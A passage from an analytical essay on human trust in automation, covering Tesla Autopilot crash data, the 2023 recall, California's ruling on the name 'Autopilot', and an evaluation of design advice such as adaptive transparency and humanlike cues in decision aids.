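The AAA Foundation's *Impact of information on consumer understanding of a partially automated driving system* gives some reason to doubt that drivers correct their expectations as they use a system, which they should do if its name affects only initial learned trust. Researchers recruited 90 people who had never driven a car with a Level 2 system, trained them briefly, and had them drive one whose system had a fictitious name.

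The U.S. Department of Transportation (2020) describes what appears to be the same study. Some participants received training that emphasized the system's limitations and the driver's responsibility. Others learned more about its capabilities and how it would reduce their workload. Many of the differences in understanding and confidence remained after the drive, and some had grown.

People learn little about what a system can't do from an uneventful drive, much as F-16 pilots learned little from ordinary flights about whether their collision-avoidance system would save them. The study doesn't show that a name alone would have such a lasting effect, because the two kinds of training gave people different information. One drive is also much less experience than an owner gets in a year.

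Displays don't reliably correct misunderstandings either. In a second study that IIHS describes, 80 people watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz. Half had received a short introduction to the dashboard icons. Most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when the system hadn't detected a car ahead because the car was out of range. Most of the untrained people also struggled to tell when the system had stopped keeping the car in its lane. Many trained people could tell but often couldn't explain why it had stopped. As on the Royal Majesty, the display showed the information, but people didn't notice or understand it.

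### Tesla's crashes and the 2023 recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated what drivers did when Autopilot met a hazard it couldn't handle. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). It set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash, or the evidence was unclear.

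In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of them, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the impact:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
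| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, even though the drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged.

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and concluded that Tesla had combined weak driver monitoring with unusually permissive operation. Autopilot also resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and switched its steering off if they persisted. Other systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering and then resumed it. NHTSA thought Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

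Some crashes resemble the Royal Majesty case, in which the mode changed silently. In 55 of the 446 crashes that NHTSA examined in most detail, drivers seem to have switched off the automatic steering without realizing it, while the car continued to control its speed. These drivers may have still been trusting the automatic steering when it was off. In 43 of the 55 cases, the crash came less than five seconds after the steering was switched off.

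These findings show that drivers using Autopilot sometimes failed to respond to hazards they had time to see. They don't show how common this was, because drivers who looked up and braked in time aren't in the crash data. Suppose 1 in 100 drivers with strict monitoring and 5 in 100 with weak monitoring are looking away when a hazard appears, and only those drivers crash. Every crash then involves an inattentive driver under both systems, but there are five times as many crashes with weak monitoring. To detect that difference, researchers need crash rates for comparable drivers and roads.

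NHTSA says the actual crash rate with Autopilot is uncertain. Tesla's cars mostly send data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve airbags. When NHTSA compared Tesla with other companies, it therefore relied on the circumstances of the crashes as well as the number of reports.

Inattention doesn't prove overtrust either, since drivers might look away because they are bored or tired. NHTSA argues separately that the name "Autopilot" may lead people to overestimate the system and trust it too much. But the crash data can't separate the effect of the name from that of weak monitoring, because the cars involved had both.

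In December 2023, Tesla recalled the cars. According to NHTSA, Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla promised five changes to improve those controls and reduce confusion about which mode the car was in. By January 2026, it had updated about 99% of the 2,031,220 cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether drivers paid more attention. When NHTSA closed its investigation in 2024, it opened a new inquiry into whether the changes worked.

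### California's case against two names

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla over its marketing, citing the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a claim that the system could make trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. In December 2025, the DMV adopted a judge's conclusion that both names were misleading and violated state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

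The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026, the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

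Tesla also went to court that month to reverse the order. It argued that the ruling was factually wrong and legally flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). Tesla said nobody could buy or use the features without seeing clear and repeated statements that they did not make the car autonomous.

The judge focused on what buyers would believe. Guessing Headlights' *Tesla faces a 90-day Ultimatum in California* quotes the proposed order as saying that a reasonable consumer would probably think a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" didn't need a driver's constant attention. A name can mislead buyers in this way without ever causing a crash, so the decision doesn't measure how much the names changed the way people drove.

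Teoh's survey doesn't test Tesla's argument about warnings, because participants heard the names without any warnings. A better experiment would vary both the name and the warning, and measure how long drivers looked away from the road. Tesla's argument would be stronger if clear warnings removed the difference between names, and weaker if drivers with "Autopilot" still looked away longer despite them.

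The recall could have helped separate the effects of monitoring and naming, because Tesla changed the controls but kept the name "Autopilot". With reliable crash rates from before and after, researchers could have estimated the effect of the new controls, after allowing for other changes to the cars and roads. The later name change is less useful. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), Tesla discontinued Autopilot itself in the United States in January 2026, so the product changed along with its name. Existing owners had also already learned to think of the system as Autopilot.

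## Design recommendations and how well the evidence supports them

California's regulator could press Tesla to drop a misleading name, but designers also need to know what to do instead. Researchers have given them a lot of advice, but much of it comes from a single experiment and some of it conflicts.

### Appropriate trust as the aim

Lee and See want designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust, and Hoff and Bashir also want design to encourage appropriate trust. One of Lee and See's examples of overtrust is an Airbus A320 crew who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft.

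This aim is hard to object to, but it doesn't tell a designer which of two screens to choose, and a trust questionnaire may not either. In the ship experiment by Carter and colleagues, students who trusted the aid more were also better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice if they heard the meaningful voice (a correlation of 0.57 between trust ratings and this ability). Among students who heard random inflections, the correlation was about zero. These figures are rough because each voice had only about 30 students. They still suggest that high ratings go with good decisions only when a feature carries useful information, which is what the designer needs to find out.

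### Advice on looks and manner

Pak and colleagues suggest humanlike features for aids that are reasonably reliable but underused. They cite research in which both younger and older adults underused aids that were as accurate as the people using them, even when a wrong answer had serious consequences. Pak told Medical Xpress (2012) that people should trust and use only reliable aids.

The app in Pak and colleagues' diabetes experiment was right 67% of the time for everyone, so the experiment doesn't show that designers can limit the picture's effect on trust to reliable aids. A company could put the same picture of a smiling doctor on a much less accurate app. They also say that recruiting people without diabetes severely limits how far the results apply to medical aids. Patients who have managed the disease for years might notice more of the errors and pay less attention to the picture.

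Based on the conditions in their model, Carter and colleagues recommend that designers first decide what useful information a humanlike feature will convey, and then how people can use it to predict errors. Their experiment supports this recommendation with a large gain in discrimination, but the voice they tested was never wrong about the aid's errors.

Carter and colleagues mention a researcher who strongly advises against giving robots a human form at all, to avoid overtrust. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, says that humanlike features can make working with a robot feel more natural, but that very humanlike robots can seem eerie.

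*Polite speech strategies and their impact on drivers' trust in autonomous vehicles* recommends that cars that speak give reasons for their requests and thank drivers for cooperating. In its two experiments, drivers rated polite vehicles as more sociable and trustworthy, and found their instructions more acceptable. Reasons and thanks may have different effects, however, because a driver who hears "please take over, because the lane markings have disappeared" can check the reason by looking at the road, while a thank-you offers nothing to check.

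Designers can also match a system's manner to its user's personality. Lee and See describe research in which computers that said "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant people, while "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones. But "definitely" and "perhaps" also indicate how certain the advice is, so if a system chooses between them to suit the user's personality, the user can no longer treat "perhaps" as a sign that the advice may be wrong.

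The best communication style may also depend on the stakes. Su (2026), in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, says that people tend to care most about reliability when risk is high and more about feeling understood when it is low. Su also says that earlier research had not established how communication style and risk jointly affect trust. Designers therefore can't assume that a warm tone will have the same effect in a medical assistant as in a shopping assistant.

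### Advice on ease of use, behaviour and control

Drivers judged a car's automation partly by its tablet, so Frison recommended that cars always show how well the automation is performing. The forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues imply that designers can get people to use a good algorithm by letting them adjust its output slightly.

*User trust here and now but not necessarily there and then* (Ekman, 2023) gives broader advice for automated vehicles, based on four user studies involving a car, a bus and a delivery robot. Participants always judged what a vehicle did together with where it did it. Ekman therefore asks designers to consider six things together: which vehicle acts, what it does, by what means, when, why and where.

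Ekman also found that people couldn't judge whether a vehicle was trustworthy when its task seemed too easy. A demonstration in an empty car park may therefore please passengers without giving them a good reason to trust the vehicle in traffic.

### Displays that adapt to the user

Detailed displays help people check advice but take time to read. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) tried to manage this trade-off with adaptive transparency, in which a system adjusts how much information it shows based on its estimates of the user's trust and workload.

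Participants searched simulated buildings, half of which contained gunmen. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour. In light armour it took 3 seconds if the building was safe, but 23 seconds if it wasn't, because an injured participant had to recover. A robot that was right 70% of the time recommended which armour to wear. At low transparency, it gave only its finding and its recommendation. At medium transparency, it added a bar showing how much danger it had sensed. At high transparency, it also showed seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could judge for themselves.

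The adaptive system goes through these steps at each building:

1. It starts with an estimate of how likely it is that the person's trust is high, and another for workload.
2. It takes into account what the robot recommends this time and whether the last recommendation was right.
3. It chooses the level of transparency with the best expected result.
4. It records whether the person follows the recommendation and how long they take to respond, then updates both estimates.

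In step 3, the system maximises a weighted sum of two rewards:

R = ζ × (decision reward) + (1 − ζ) × (response-time reward)

Both rewards are negative and measured in seconds, so a bad choice of armour and a slow response both lower R. A ζ of 0.5 weights the two rewards equally, and a higher ζ puts more weight on good decisions.

The researchers fitted the model to data from 196 people. It estimates that people with high trust follow 97.87% of recommendations, that people with low trust reject 99.71%, and that about 87% of people start with high trust. If someone then rejects a recommendation, the estimated probability that their trust is high drops to about

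0.0213 × 0.8714 / (0.0213 × 0.8714 + 0.9971 × 0.1286) ≈ 0.13

before the model allows for changes in trust between buildings.

When ζ was 0.5, the system never showed the thermal images because they slowed people down too much. When ζ was 0.91 or 0.95, it showed them if the person's trust was very probably high, so that the person wouldn't follow a wrong recommendation without checking it.

Akash and colleagues tested these three versions in two further experiments, with 100 and 97 people in the final data. People made the best decisions when they always saw the thermal images, but they responded faster with less detail. The adaptive versions fell between the fixed high and low displays on both measures. With ζ at 0.91, people made better decisions than with a fixed medium display but responded more slowly. Adaptation therefore gave designers more ways to balance speed against accuracy, but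 it didn't improve decisions beyond the best fixed display.

A system that switched between displays at random would probably also have fallen in between. The researchers didn't test one, so the results can't show that estimating trust helped. A better comparison would show some people the sequence of displays that the system had chosen for somebody else, so that they saw the same mix of detail but it was unrelated to their own trust.

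It is also doubtful that the system was estimating trust. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice takes an average of

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds

compared with 7 in heavy armour. A person who sees only the recommendation should therefore wear heavy armour every time, even if they correctly believe that the robot is 70% reliable. The model treats the two recommendations separately, but it still takes a refusal of light armour as a sign of low trust. Some of what it calls trust may simply be caution about injury.

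Akash and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The model assumes that trust and workload don't affect each other. They also fitted it to people whose display stayed the same throughout each mission, although the adaptive display sometimes changed rapidly. The robot's reliability never changed, so the tests can't show whether the system would help people notice a decline.

*Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) proposes nearly the opposite rule, showing people more when their trust is low. Its mathematical method looks for the smallest display that keeps users aware of what matters for their task and suits their level of trust. In one example, a robot with a camera moves along a line and has to stay above a minimum speed. A user with high trust needs only a speed reading. A user with very low trust would see the robot's position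 and the camera's direction, and could work out the robot's speed and acceleration from the changes in position. The paper also applies the method to a model of a power grid, but this was a calculation, not an experiment with operators.

The two rules conflict because they are meant to prevent different mistakes. Vinod and colleagues assume that the automation does what the user asks, so a trusting user loses little by seeing less information. The robot in the armour experiment was wrong 30% of the time, so trusting users had the most to gain from the thermal images. If a system can fail, showing less information to users who trust it gives the least help to the people least likely to look for errors.

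### The evidence behind each recommendation

| Recommendation | Source | Evidence | What researchers measured | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for appropriate trust | Lee and See; Hoff and Bashir | Two research reviews | Trust and reliance | Varied between studies |
| Add humanlike cues to reliable aids that people under-use | Pak and colleagues | One experiment, 60 app users | Ratings and reliance | 67% |
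| Decide what useful information a humanlike feature will convey | Carter and colleagues | One experiment, 93 students | Ratings and discrimination | 50% |
| Have cars give reasons and thank drivers | *Polite speech strategies and their impact on drivers' trust in autonomous vehicles* | Two experiments | Ratings | – |
| Always show how well a car's automation is performing | Frison | One simulator experiment, which didn't test such a display | Ratings | 75% and 100% |
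| Let people adjust an algorithm slightly | Dietvorst and colleagues | Several experiments with hundreds of people | Reliance and forecast accuracy | Average error of about 17.5 percentiles |
| Consider what a vehicle does together with where it does it | Ekman | Four user studies | Trust | – |
| Adapt detail to estimated trust and workload | Akash and colleagues | One experiment to fit the model, two to test it | Quality and speed of decisions | 70% |
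| Show more detail when trust is low | Vinod and colleagues | Mathematical method | – | Assumes correct automation |

Of the sources in this table, only Carter and colleagues measured discrimination directly. The decision scores in the armour experiment are related to discrimination because they fell when people followed dangerous advice, but they also depended on how serious each mistake was.

The diabetes app, the ship aid and the armour robot were each right between 50% and 70% of the time. Recommendations based on them may not apply to a system that is right 98% of the time. Its users would see few errors, so they would have less reason to check its advice and less chance to learn what a warning means.

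### Whether to raise trust on purpose

Supporters of pleasing design can point to the harm undertrust causes. The Air Force units that flew with their collision-avoidance system off went without a protection that later saved pilots' lives. People who ignore a good medical aid may also be worse off.

Some evidence suggests that a humanlike manner can benefit users. Pak and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Bickmore and colleagues in which older adults with a humanlike conversational agent walked significantly more over two months, while those who received only pamphlets did not. But the agent may have worked simply because it reminded them to walk.

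According to APS's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers' Trust*, Waytz and colleagues gave the self-driving car Iris a name and voice because they expected people to have more trust in technology to do its job competently if it seemed to have a humanlike mind. That extra trust is deserved if the car is competent, but the name and voice would make an incompetent car seem just as thoughtful.

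A strong objection to pleasing design is that continuous feedback on performance, as in Dzindolet's research, is a more honest remedy, because the feedback would change if the aid got worse. But people have to try a system before they can get feedback on their own use of it. *Testing the Efficacy of Human-Human Trust Repair Strategies with Machines* describes humanlike looks and politeness as mainly ways of forming initial trust. Pleasing design is therefore easiest to defend as a way of getting people to try a system that they will then see succeed or fail.

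A system whose accuracy changes after release is a hard test for this defence. Take the friendlier face from the worked example, which raised acceptance of correct advice by about 14 percentage points and of wrong advice by 20. Let r be the system's reliability, and suppose that accepting a wrong answer is c times as bad as rejecting a correct one. The face helps if

0.143 × r > c × 0.20 × (1 − r)

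| How many times worse it is to accept a wrong answer (c) | Reliability above which the face helps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 93% |

Suppose a company puts this face on a symptom checker that is right 95% of the time, and that c is 10. Per 100 answers, the face does as much good as getting users to accept about 3.6 correct answers they would otherwise have rejected. An update then lowers the checker's reliability to 85%, and users accept advice at the same rates as before. The face now does as much harm per 100 answers as making users reject about 17.9 correct ones. The checker would have to give about five answers at 95% reliability for every one at 85% for the benefit to offset the harm.

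Users might become warier after the update, but they could easily miss the change. The old version averaged one error per 20 answers. Even if users found out about every error, about 18% of them would see no more than one in their next 20 answers.

The company could reduce the danger by continuing to measure accuracy and removing the face if reliability fell too far. Trust would probably take time to fall, since it adjusts gradually in the equation Lee and See report. The company would also have a commercial reason not to make its product look less trustworthy just after it got worse.

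Opponents of pleasing design usually prefer features that carry information, but an update can make those misleading too. For example, the ship aid's voice might rise in fog because the aid makes its errors there. If a new version starts making errors in clear weather, the voice will sound sure when the aid is wrong, and the people who learned to listen to it will be the most misled. The designers can fix this by retesting the voice after every update and changing when it rises. They can't fix a face that always smiles this way, because its expression doesn't change with the risk of error.
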